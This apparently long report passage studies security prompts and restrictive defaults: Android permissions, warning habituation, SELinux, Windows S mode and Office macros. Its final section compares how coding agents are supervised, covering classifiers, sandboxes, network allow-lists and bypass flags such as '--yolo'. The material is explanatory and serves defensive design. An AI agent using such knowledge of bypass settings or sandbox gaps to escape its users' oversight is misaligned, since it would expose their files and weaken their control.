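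Many people also misunderstood what they read. Each survey participant answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But the coffee-shop participants also did poorly when they explained the permissions of an app they already used, getting 39% right on average.

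Some of the mistakes came from the design. Android listed permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. Working out what an app could not do was even harder. When Felt and colleagues asked whether an app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, only 9 of 25 people answered correctly, and one of those who got it wrong had done some Android programming. To rule this out, a person had to know that sending texts required a separate permission, one of Android's 134.

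Five of the 25 participants could describe deciding against an app because of its permissions, though two of those five understood few of the permissions on their own phones. Six people had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, so a small number of attentive users may have protected others by complaining publicly.

Felt and colleagues advised against letting users approve permissions one at a time until users understood permissions better. They expected this to make the system more complicated "without increasing user control". Google introduced individual approval in 2015 despite this advice.

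### The reasons people give for their answers

For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 Americans for six weeks after that change. An app on the participants' phones detected when they answered a permission prompt and often showed them a survey asking for their reasons.

Participants approved 84% of requests, not much less than Vista users had, but about half of them refused at least one. In 41% of refusals, they thought the app shouldn't need the permission, and in 40% they expected it to work without it. They also commonly refused because they could always allow it later, so some may have been refusing first to see whether anything broke. In 68% of approvals, they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission. They wanted "the permission screen to go away" in 10% of approvals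 and 13% of refusals.

These answers make the decisions look fairly thoughtful, but people can give a sensible reason for something they did without thinking. The survey questions may also have made participants think more about the next prompt.

In a study by Bonné and colleagues, participants said moments after approving a permission request that they minded giving the access in 10% of cases. At the end of the study, they were asked how they would feel about particular apps having particular data, without being told that the apps already had access to it. In 29% of cases, they said they were not at all comfortable. The difference doesn't show that people changed their minds, because the final questions also covered older decisions and were more concrete. For example, someone who allows "storage" may think the app needs to save a file, and not realise that it can now see their photographs.

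An approval can also cover uses that the person never considered. Bonné and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Wijesekera and others, who recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions. After a week, they showed the participants screenshots from those moments. The participants would have liked to block about a third of the uses. A runtime prompt usually appears only the first time, so if Ana allows a map app to use her location, her answer may also apply when she isn't looking at the map.

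### Expected and unexpected requests

The largest of these field studies, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), covered 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. It recorded about 36,000 decisions on participants' own phones, following each person for 30 days. People refused 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in the American study. The average refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, where only 73 people took part.

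People refused 26.9% of the requests they said they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had. If unexpected requests are more likely to be bad ones, this comparison is a little like the test with planted requests. However, participants said whether they had expected a request only after answering it, and refusing it may have made them more likely to call it unexpected. Cao and colleagues had also asked people, when they installed an app, which permissions they thought it would need. By that measure the gap was much smaller, with people refusing 14.2% of unexpected requests and 10.2% of expected ones. Part of the difference between the two measures may be real, because people learn what an app does by using it. By either measure, people approved most of the requests they had not expected.

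Participants would have preferred to give only temporary access in 24% of the approvals the researchers asked about. Android 10 had just added an option to share location only while an app was in use, and participants with that version chose that option for two thirds of the location requests they approved.

### What an explanation changes

Some developers show a short explanation before the system's prompt. In the ten-country study, people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. But developers who explain their requests may also make apps that people trust more, which could account for some of the difference. The way the researchers counted refusals also makes the comparison less reliable.

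Some apps put a "not now" button on the explanation itself, and a person who taps it may never see Android's prompt. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English-language messages alone, but left them out of their refusal rates. They recorded 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in Android's prompt. By a rough calculation, adding fewer than 200 refusals to that group would make the refusal rates with and without explanations equal, so the explanations may not have reduced refusals at all.

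The experiment in *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems. It used working imitations of 30 apps, each in four versions. The app asked for a permission either when it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation that named the task, such as "This app requires access to your camera to ...". The researchers recruited 473 people online and collected about 1,800 decisions.

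People approved 74% of requests that came at the start without an explanation, and 92% of requests that came at the relevant moment with an explanation. The explanation affected approval more than the timing did. It also made people feel better informed, especially at the start, when they had little other information.

When Elbitar and colleagues asked participants what an app's explanation for its permission request had said, only 49% of the answers were correct. The apps were imitations, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would on their own phones. More importantly, the experiment included no dishonest explanations, so it shows that explanations make people more willing to approve requests, but not that they help people recognize which requests to refuse. A malicious developer can also write a plausible explanation. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000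 Android apps that found that many explanations were wrong.

Developers made little use of either method. Elbitar and colleagues found 2,569 requests in real apps, of which 70% came at the start and only 16% had an explanation. About half of those explanations added nothing to the system's prompt.

### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. It is involuntary and happens with many kinds of stimulus. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that.

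Lower brain activity when people see a warning again doesn't prove that they will make worse decisions, because seeing the same thing again may simply take less effort. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier behavioural experiments that come closer to showing that. In one, people clicked through a dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. In another, showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change to about a third. But few people at home see so many warnings in one sitting.

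Vance and colleagues therefore ran two longer experiments. In the first, participants viewed warnings in a scanner on five consecutive working days while a camera tracked their eyes. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks, and they heeded warnings about the apps' permissions less and less.

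As a remedy, they showed some participants "polymorphic" warnings, which changed from one appearance to the next by, for example, turning red, growing or jiggling. People continued to heed these more consistently, 20% more of the time according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a statement from the researchers' university. However, a prompt with no fixed appearance may be easier to fake. Vance also advised designers, in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), to be "as judicious as possible" about how many warnings they show.

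One objection to much of this research is that participants had almost nothing to lose by ignoring a warning. *Replication* (2019) repeated an earlier habituation study, then ran a version in which participants earned a bonus for following a security dialog's instructions and lost it if they ignored them. Habituation affected participants' answers in both versions.

More recent work suggests that reducing the number of security prompts may not be enough to keep users' attention. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and one brain-scanning experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before, even if they could consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. These experiments extend the earlier findings but don't directly replicate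 them. They also mean that frequent interruptions from other programs can make users pay less attention to a prompt, even if it is rare and carefully written.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Web browsers provide the best evidence that people don't ignore every warning. In a 2008 laboratory study, Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent people imitation phishing emails that linked to fake websites designed to steal their passwords. When the browser blocked the page with a warning, 79% of participants heeded it, but only one person heeded a milder warning that did not interrupt them. The study resembles the test with planted requests. Vance and colleagues note that even in this study, the people who ignored a warning tended to be those who recognised it from before.

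*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined over 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate, the file that proves a site's identity, but 70% of Chrome's.

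Habituation may account for some of that last difference. Firefox normally remembered that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again. Certificate warnings are also often false alarms, caused by legitimate website owners making mistakes with their certificates. Malware warnings are rarer and more often right.

In 2015 Felt, by then at Google, and others described a new certificate warning for Chrome in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They said they had failed in their goal of helping people understand the danger better. But many more people turned back, because the design gave the safe choice a prominent button and made the way to continue less visible.

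This success is hard to repeat with permission prompts. A browser shows a malware warning because it has evidence against the page, so it can recommend leaving. Windows usually has no such evidence when an installer requests administrator rights, and if it recommended refusing every time, people who followed the advice couldn't install any program that needs those rights. A phone similarly has no way to determine whether the user wants to share their contacts.

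### What prompts can do for the user

Prompts work best when the user has information that the system lacks. If Ana's slideshow app requests access to her calendar, she knows she never wanted it to use her appointments, and she can refuse without understanding how Android works. But however carefully she reads a prompt, she can't tell whether an app with a good reason to read her photographs will also upload them to a stranger, because the prompt doesn't include that information.

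The runtime studies suggest that people use the first kind of knowledge. They refused about one request in six, often because they didn't see why the app needed the access. With Android's old list, they would have had to grant that access or do without the app. Refusing these requests protects privacy even if nobody ever catches a malicious app by reading a prompt. This benefit depends on being able to say no and still use the app, which is often impossible with UAC because an installer without administrator rights may not install anything.

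The number of programs that caused UAC prompts fell sharply during a period when users approved about nine in ten prompts, so the prompts evidently put pressure on developers by annoying users, without users having to refuse them. The prompts also take users' time, and each one about a badly written but harmless program makes users less likely to read one about a dangerous program.

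## Where restrictive defaults failed, and how the cases compare

Most Vista users left UAC on, and phones and the Mac App Store got developers to accept a sandbox. These are all successes, so comparing them with each other doesn't reveal which of their shared features made them work. Three other attempts failed or nearly did: a Linux security policy that broke ordinary use, a Windows sandbox that developers could ignore, and a block on Office macros that Microsoft withdrew and then restored.

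### SELinux in Fedora

The US National Security Agency originally developed Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which adds a second access check to the Linux kernel, on top of ordinary file permissions. Every file and running program carries a label, and the kernel refuses any access that no rule in the system's policy permits. This is a fail-safe default, so if somebody forgets to write a rule, a program stops working.

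In early 2004, Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, tested a "strict" SELinux policy that covered the whole system. After talking to colleagues at Red Hat, Walters (2004) wrote in *please try SELinux again* that a high percentage of Fedora's developers had turned SELinux off during the test. When Fedora Core 2 came out in May, SELinux was off by default. People who wanted it had to type an extra word when they started the installer, according to Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux*.

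According to the Fedora Project, the test had exposed hundreds of problems in the strict policy. Its developers also concluded that no single strict policy could suit all the ways people used Fedora. Anyone who changed the standard installation would have needed an expert to adapt the rules. So they wrote a "targeted" policy, which confined a few background services and left everything else unconfined. *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (Paiz, 2004) quotes a message in which Daniel Walsh of Red Hat called this taking "a step back". Fedora Core 3 turned on the targeted policy by default that November.

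In *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*, Edge (2004) counted nine confined services, all of which used the network, and worked through the rules for `ntpd`, which keeps the computer's clock accurate by consulting time servers. The rules allow `ntpd` to use the network and its own port, read random numbers from the system, raise its own priority, and use a short list of files, including the "drift file", where it records how fast the clock runs. Edge found the level of detail "rather eye opening" for such a simple program.

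Suppose Ana runs Fedora and an attacker takes over `ntpd` through a flaw in its code. Under either the targeted or the strict policy, the attacker can't use `ntpd` to read her photographs, because no rule allows it. The targeted policy doesn't restrict her login session, so her slideshow program can read the photographs and upload them. The strict policy also had rules for login sessions, so any program she used could fail if it did something the policy writers had not anticipated.

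Even `ntpd` can fail this way. If Ana configured it to keep its drift file in an unusual folder, SELinux would probably block access to the file. Fedora's developers could anticipate most such arrangements for nine services, but not for every program on every user's computer.

The targeted policy therefore succeeded partly because its scope was narrower. It protected the system from attackers on the network but did not limit the ambient authority of the programs Ana ran herself.

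SELinux was also easy to turn off. With a single command, an administrator could switch a running system to "permissive" mode, in which SELinux reports violations but doesn't prevent them. Some people who had turned SELinux off during the first test didn't see the improved policy because their setting survived the upgrade, so Walters had to ask them to turn it back on and try again. Administrators kept disabling SELinux long after the original reason for doing so had gone. Installation guides for server software often included it as a first step, and a website called Stop Disabling SELinux exists to discourage the habit. These examples don't show how common the habit is.

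Android has used SELinux on every phone for years, and Android 9 used it to give each app separate rules. SELinux could therefore confine ordinary apps when they all had the same structure and kept their files in predictable places, whereas Fedora users installed whatever software they wanted and set it up in their own ways.

### Windows store apps and S mode

In 2012, Microsoft introduced sandboxed apps in Windows 8 and distributed them through its own store. Developers had to declare which resources an app would use, much as Apple's developers declare entitlements. But traditional desktop programs still ran on the same computers with all of the user's access. Desktop programs also worked on Windows 7, which most customers still had, while store apps didn't, so few developers had a reason to write for the sandbox.

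Microsoft also sold Windows RT, a version for tablets on which people could install only apps from the Windows store. This gave Microsoft as much control as Apple had over the iPhone, but few people bought tablets with so few apps, which gave developers little reason to write more. In 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its own RT tablet, the Surface RT. Three years later it began to admit converted desktop programs to the store. Most of these ran outside the sandbox, so Windows no longer confined every program in the store.

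Microsoft tried again in 2017 with Windows 10 S, which ran only programs from the store. It came on inexpensive computers, many of them for schools, and on Microsoft's Surface Laptop. Owners could switch to ordinary Windows but not back.

Thurrott's *Windows 10 S is Dead, Long Live S Mode* reported in February 2018, citing Microsoft documents, that 60% of users had stayed with Windows 10 S. Of those who left, 60% did so within 24 hours of getting the computer, while 83% of those still using it after seven days stayed. The figures exclude the Surface Laptop, so they describe only low-end computers from other manufacturers.

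If all three percentages describe the same group of computers, we can estimate when people left. Out of 100 buyers, 40 left, 24 of them on the first day. About 72 must have stayed through the first week, since 83% of 72 gives the 60 who stayed for good. So about four people left during the rest of that week and another 12 left later.

This pattern suggests that many people left as soon as they tried to install a familiar program. Google Chrome, the most popular web browser, was not in the store. Some may have planned to leave even before they bought the computer. Those who stayed may have been content with the limits or used only the programs that came with the computer.

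The 60% who stayed in S mode were more than Thurrott's writer had expected, but a smaller share than the 88% of Vista users who had UAC on, by Microsoft's count. UAC let people run almost any program they wanted. People who left S mode gave up its protection completely, because it offered no way to allow one outside program and keep the restriction for the rest.

In March 2018 Microsoft turned Windows 10 S from a separate edition into a mode that computer makers could enable in the ordinary editions. According to Thurrott, Microsoft had planned to charge Pro users $49 to leave S mode, but Mackie (2018) reported in *Microsoft Plans To Fold 'S Mode' into All Windows 10 Editions* that leaving would be free for everyone. Microsoft said it expected most customers to stay. Desktop developers could safely ignore S mode, since any customer who wanted their programs could leave it in a few minutes.

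### Office macros from the internet

A macro is a program inside a document. People use macros to automate repetitive tasks in spreadsheets, and criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s. For years, Microsoft Office opened downloaded documents with macros off and showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button. One click ran the macro with all the user's access. Criminals added text to their documents telling readers to click the button, for example by claiming that the contents would not appear otherwise.

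In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove this button for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes how the new default works on Windows. Suppose Ana is emailed a spreadsheet that contains a macro. Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web to the file, which records that it came from the internet. When Ana opens the spreadsheet, Office detects the label, blocks the macro and shows a warning with a "Learn More" button. To run the macro, she has to find the file in its folder, open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

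Companies could avoid this for files they relied on. Office still ran macros that were signed by a trusted publisher or stored in a trusted folder. It also exempted files in which the user had clicked "Enable Content" before the change, so people didn't lose the macros they already used.

The block reached most customers in June 2022, and Microsoft withdrew it in early July without first announcing the withdrawal publicly. The Stack reported that a customer discovered it when he tried to reproduce the new warning and it didn't appear. Microsoft cited user feedback but, as ITPro's *Microsoft confirms VBA macro backtrack is only "temporary"* noted, did not say what the feedback was. HKCERT's *Microsoft says decision to unblock Office macros is temporary* mentions customers who couldn't find the "Unblock" box and administrators who feared that staff would have to unblock several documents every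 day.

Microsoft restored the block on 27 July. It said it had clarified its instructions, including those on what to do with files on a company's shared drive, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022). It gave the slowest group of business customers until January 2023.

#### What attackers did next

Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted attackers' email campaigns before and during these changes. In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), it reported that the use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. By Computer Weekly's figures, these container and shortcut campaigns rose from about 70 to almost 200, while campaigns with the main kind of macro fell from just under 70 to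 about 21.

A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disc image. Attackers liked ISO files because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside it, so Office treated the document as a local file and offered the old button to enable macros. Other attackers stopped using macros and put a shortcut inside the container to start the malicious program directly. Ireland's national cybersecurity centre warned about the new tactics in June 2022, in *Changing Criminal Tactics in Response to Microsoft’s Blocking of Internet Macros*.

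Most of the 66% fall came before the block reached ordinary customers, so the block itself can't have caused it. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers began working on alternatives when Microsoft announced its plans, and that the withdrawal in July made no notable difference. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of Excel macro. The 2023 figures are better evidence about the default. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reported that, by May, macros had barely appeared in that year's campaigns.

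Attackers then tried one method after another, hiding malicious code in web pages attached to emails, linking to it from PDFs, and embedding it in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) describes a surge in OneNote attacks in early 2023, after which Microsoft planned to restrict OneNote files too. By mid-2023, Proofpoint's researchers had not seen attackers find a dependable replacement for macros.

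By 2025 one popular attack method, ClickFix, needed no file at all. A web page persuades people to copy a malicious command and run it themselves. Microsoft (2025) lists ClickFix among the main new ways of breaking in, and VOI's *Microsoft Warns ClickFix Attacks Are Increasing Sharply* reports that one Microsoft security team attributed 47% of break-ins to it over a year. But a different Microsoft team attributed only 10% of the cases it investigated to social engineering (attacks that trick people) and another 6% to phishing, which it counted separately. The teams see different customers and may classify attacks differently, so neither team's figures reliably estimate ClickFix's share. It is also unclear how much the macro block contributed to ClickFix's rise.

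Blocking macros closed one route to Ana's files, but it didn't change what a malicious program could do once she had started it. The block had some value because it made attackers spend effort on new routes. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infected computers, so we can't tell from its figures how many people the block protected.

The block also worked without users learning to recognise bad documents. Office had shown warnings for years, and users could still run any macro they wanted under the new default, but Microsoft had removed the easy way to do it. Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning had a similar effect by making the option to bypass it less visible.

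### The platforms compared

In the table below, "control of distribution" means that the company behind the platform decides which software people can install. The outcomes do not all measure the same thing.

| Case | Existing software to preserve | Control of distribution | Deadline | Workable path inside the limits | Prompts | Opting out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAC (2007) | A great deal | None | None | Yes, with redirection for old programs | Frequent at first | Easy | 88% of users had it on, and far fewer programs caused prompts |
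| Phone sandboxes (2008) | None | Full on iPhones, partial on Android | Not needed | Yes | Few at first | Hard | Nearly all apps confined |
| Android runtime permissions (2015) | A great deal | Google Play only | 2018 | Yes | Moderate | Easy for developers until 2018 | Mandatory for every maintained app on Google Play |
| Mac App Sandbox (2011) | A great deal | Store only | June 2012 | For most apps | Few | Developers could sell elsewhere | 93.5% of store apps sandboxed, 10.9% on MacUpdate |
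| SELinux, strict (2004) | A great deal | None | None | Only with expert help | None | Easy | Fedora replaced it |
| SELinux, targeted (2004) | A great deal, mostly exempt | None | None | Yes | None | Easy | Stayed on by default |
| Windows 8 store apps (2012) | A great deal, all exempt | Store apps only | None | Limited | Few | Developers could write desktop programs | Most developers ignored it |
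| Windows 10 S (2017) | A great deal, mostly blocked | Full until the user left | None | Limited | Few | Easy but irreversible | 40% of users left |
| Office macro block (2022) | Many documents | None | None for macro authors | Yes, after clearer instructions | None | Several steps per file | Attackers nearly abandoned macros |

Nine cases are too few to separate six factors, especially because some of the factors usually occur together. Both companies that set deadlines for outside developers also ran a store that could enforce them, so we can't tell from these cases how well a deadline works without a store. The phones of 2008 combined new hardware, new stores and no old software. The cases aren't independent either, since Apple, Google and Microsoft learned from one another and three of the nine were Microsoft's attempts to change Windows itself. The cases can still count against an explanation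 that predicts the wrong outcome for one of them.

#### Fear of attacks

Fear of attacks helps explain why some of these projects began, but it is a poor explanation of how they turned out. Worms led Microsoft to spend far more on security, yet criminals had used macros for more than 20 years before the company changed the default. Apple required the sandbox in its Mac store when most Mac users had never had malicious software. Fedora's users faced the same attackers under the strict policy they rejected and the targeted policy that replaced it.

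#### Control of the store

The difference between Apple's Mac store and MacUpdate is hard to explain without Apple's power to refuse apps. Google's ban on reading text messages also depended on its store. But UAC, targeted SELinux and the macro block lasted without such power, and Android apps from outside Google Play ran in the same sandbox as apps from the store. Windows RT is the clearest evidence that controlling distribution isn't enough, because Microsoft had complete control there and still failed. A store gives its owner power over developers only if it has customers they want to reach. Apple and Google already had those customers when they tightened their rules, whereas Microsoft was trying to attract them with a store that had few apps.

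#### New hardware

Phones had no old software to break, which probably made confinement much easier. Yet Windows RT tablets were new too, and no existing program could run on them. The difference may have been what buyers expected. Few people in 2008 thought a phone should run their office software, but many who bought something called Windows expected it to run Windows programs. New hardware also can't explain the macro block or targeted SELinux, because people received both on computers they already owned.

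#### Compatibility work

SELinux is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison. Its two policies used the same mechanism on the same operating system within a single year, and the one that left existing programs alone lasted. The comparison is imperfect because the targeted policy also protected much less, and its developers had learned from the first attempt.

Keeping old software working was not enough to make Windows 8 succeed, however. It ran desktop programs almost exactly as before, so their developers could ignore the sandbox. Android's exemption for older apps had the same effect until Google ended it. Vista's designers avoided this by making compatibility slightly unpleasant. Most old programs kept working, but those that needed administrator rights kept triggering prompts.

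#### Annoyance

Annoying prompts probably pushed many Windows developers to fix their programs. But the strict SELinux policy also annoyed people, and they turned it off. Windows 10 S frustrated people who wanted ordinary programs, and many left within a day. By contrast, phones and targeted SELinux confined software with few or no prompts.

Annoying users seems to get developers to change their programs when the developer can remove the annoyance more easily than the user can escape it. Many developers could stop UAC prompts by storing files in a different folder, and most users didn't bother to turn UAC off. A developer whose program didn't run on Windows 10 S had to prepare a version for the store, while the customer only had to leave S mode. In Fedora, many of the faults were in the policy itself, so developers of the affected programs couldn't have fixed them.

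#### A workable path and a reason to take it

The restrictive defaults that lasted all gave people a way to continue most existing tasks within the limits. This explanation risks becoming circular if we call a way workable just because people used it. But in two of the failures, we can identify the obstacles independently of the outcome. Fedora's developers found hundreds of problems in testing, and people with Windows 10 S couldn't install the most popular browser.

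Where developers could avoid the limits without penalty, as many Mac developers did by staying outside Apple's store, they needed more than a workable way to comply. Something also had to make the old way harder to keep using, such as UAC's prompts or a store's deadline. Targeted SELinux is an exception because Fedora's developers wrote the rules, so the developers of the confined services didn't have to change anything.

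The macro block is the only one of these defaults that its maker withdrew and then restored with, as far as Microsoft disclosed, only the instructions changed. Some complaints came from people who could not find how to unblock a file, and clearer instructions may have helped them. But companies also had several more weeks to prepare before the block returned.

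## What coding agents may do by default

In 2025, Claude Code interrupted its users every few steps to ask for approval. By December 2026 it no longer did so by default, and neither did two of its main competitors. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command needs to go beyond it. Claude Code uses a second model to check commands in the user's place. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, relies partly on each method.

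### The defaults compared

The table covers ordinary interactive use on a programmer's own computer. Except for the note on Windows containers, the entries for Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI describe versions from late 2025.

| Agent | Default mode | Sandbox | Network access | Bypass setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode: a classifier reviews most commands | Optional | Open to commands that pass review; with the sandbox on, only approved addresses | `bypassPermissions`, or `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
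| Codex | Works freely inside the sandbox, asks to go beyond it | On | Off | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |
| Cursor (now Grok Build) | Auto-review: sandbox plus classifier | On for commands that can run in it | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites | "Run Everything" |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before edits and commands | Optional | Open | `--yolo` |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Asks before edits and commands | None in 2025; Windows containers since 2026 | Open to approved commands | `--allow-all-tools` |

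Two of these products have since changed owners or names. According to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*, Google set 18 June 2026 as the date to stop serving individual users of Gemini CLI and directed them to a new product, Antigravity CLI. Companies with paid licences kept Gemini CLI (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November but kept its agent software.

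Codex's default depends on whether the project folder is under version control, which records every version of the code so that people can undo changes. Codex recommends the mode in the table for version-controlled folders and a read-only mode for others, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about its default. *Run Modes* states that Auto-review has been the recommended default since 29 May 2026, while another page states that terminal commands need approval by default. Still, Cursor is clearly moving away from prompting for every command. A week before Auto-review arrived, it withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode from new users. Anyone who still wants a prompt for every command has to choose the mode that allows only listed commands and leave the list empty.

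All three agents that have moved away from constant prompts restrict writing much more than reading. Codex can change files only in the project and a few temporary folders, but can read files almost anywhere on the computer. Cursor's sandbox and, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's optional sandbox have the same imbalance. If Ana runs one of these agents in a folder of code, it can usually open the photographs in a neighboring folder, and only the network rules can stop it from sending them to a stranger's server.

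Some coding agents have begun to restrict access outside the project. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that requires approval for reads outside the project, though it is off by default. In auto mode, Claude Code now prompts the user for approval the first time its file tools try to reach outside the project, and the user can make a refusal permanent.

### Bypass mode and the name "yolo"

"Yolo", short for "you only live once", is slang that programmers use for taking a risk without checking first. Cursor seems to have brought the term to coding agents. By early 2025, it had a "yolo mode" that let the agent run terminal commands without asking. Cursor later dropped the name, but other companies had already adopted it. In Codex, `--yolo` is an official short form of `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. The long name was presumably meant to make people hesitate, but the short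 form leaves out the warning.

The `--yolo` flag carries different risks in different tools. In Codex, it removes both the sandbox and the prompts, while a separate option stops the prompts but keeps the sandbox. In 2025, Gemini CLI turned its sandbox on by default with `--yolo`.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several restrictions on Claude Code's bypass mode. Users must enable it when they start the program, and the first time they must accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Claude Code ignores a request for bypass mode in a project's own settings file, so a project that Ana downloads can't turn off her agent's prompts. On Macs and Linux, Claude Code also won't start in this mode with full administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox.

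Even then, a few prompts remain. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder, for example, Claude Code asks first and shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the deletion and lets the agent continue with other work. This keeps an unanswered prompt from stalling the agent while the user is away, a problem UAC never had. But a later version added a variable, with "even more dangerously skip permissions" in its name, that lets users turn off this prompt too.

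### Installing one package under three designs

Suppose Ana is building a website for her photographs and asks an agent to add a slideshow. The agent chooses a package and runs `npm install` to download it from a public registry into the project folder. A package can include a script that runs during installation, and this one includes a malicious script that searches for photographs and uploads them.

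#### A prompt for each action

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and shows Ana the command, `npm install` followed by a plausible package name. If she approves, the command and the package's install script both run with her account's access. The prompt appeared before the command ran, but it didn't show what the script would do, just as a phone's request for access to her photos doesn't show where the app will send them.

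#### A sandbox that asks at its edge

Codex starts the command without asking, inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, every program the command starts has the same limits, so the script can't escape them by launching another program. The command can write to the project folder but can't contact the registry, so Codex asks Ana to approve network access. She gets one prompt for the installation and none for the dozens of edits and tests around it. However, her approval covers the whole command, including the script.

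If Ana has turned on Claude Code's sandbox outside auto mode, she gets a narrower prompt, to approve the registry's domain. Commands reach the network through a relay program that permits only approved domains. If she allows the registry's domain, npm can download the package, but the script still can't connect to the stranger's server.

Cursor doesn't prompt the user here because npm's registry is on its built-in list of allowed domains. The list reduces interruptions during ordinary work, but it also includes large general-purpose sites such as github.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can let data leak.

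#### A classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code sends the command to the classifier instead of to Ana. The default rules allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists as dependencies. This package isn't listed, so the classifier has to decide whether Ana's request covers it. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and may write the slideshow without the package. If the classifier allows the command, the script runs with Ana's access, because the sandbox is off by default.

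Ana can combine the two protections by turning on the sandbox in auto mode. The agent then lists the addresses a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, those addresses open for that command only. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, because the installation can reach the registry only for as long as it needs to, and nobody has to remember to close the connection afterwards.

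### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

Codex could use existing sandboxing tools on Macs and Linux, but Windows had none that suited it. In September 2025, people using Codex on Windows could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on Full Access, which removed all restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI created a third option, a sandbox for Windows.

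#### Three tools that did not fit

AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced for Windows 8 store apps, strongly isolates apps whose needs can be specified in advance. A coding agent's needs can't be, because it may run Git, Python, a compiler and whatever else the task turns out to require, and each of those programs relies on its own files.

Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that runs a separate copy of Windows. It can run almost any program, and everything in it is deleted when the user closes it. But Codex has to work on the user's real project with the tools they have already installed. Windows Sandbox is also not available on Windows Home.

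Integrity levels, which stop ordinary programs from changing elevated ones, looked more promising. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and labelled the project folder low as well, so that Windows would block writing everywhere else. But labelling the folder low would also have let any other low-integrity program, such as a hijacked browser, change the code.

#### A prototype without administrator rights

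The first working version combined two features of Windows permissions. Windows identifies accounts and groups by security identifiers, or SIDs, and a program can create an artificial SID that doesn't belong to any person. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change the project folder, except for a few protected subfolders such as the one that holds Git's records.

Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice. Windows first checks that the user's account has permission, then that at least one identity on a short list attached to the token also has permission. Codex's list included `sandbox-write`. If a command tried to overwrite a picture in Ana's photo folder, it would pass the first check because her account can write there, but it would fail the second because no identity on the list can.

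This controlled files well but not the network. Only an administrator can normally add rules to Windows Firewall, and OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights. So the prototype changed the settings that common tools read before connecting, directing those tools to an address where nothing answered. Wiesen called this protection "advisory". A program could still connect if it ignored those settings, whether it was malicious or just not written to read them.

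Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem, because Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to an artificial SID on a token's list. A rule against Ana's account would have cut off her browser's network access too, and a rule against Python would have cut it off for every Python program she ran.

#### Separate accounts

OpenAI therefore runs the agent's commands under separate user accounts. During setup, which needs an administrator's approval, Codex creates two local users called `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account, so it applies to every program the agent runs there but not to Ana's programs. The write-restricted token from the prototype still limits which files a command can change.

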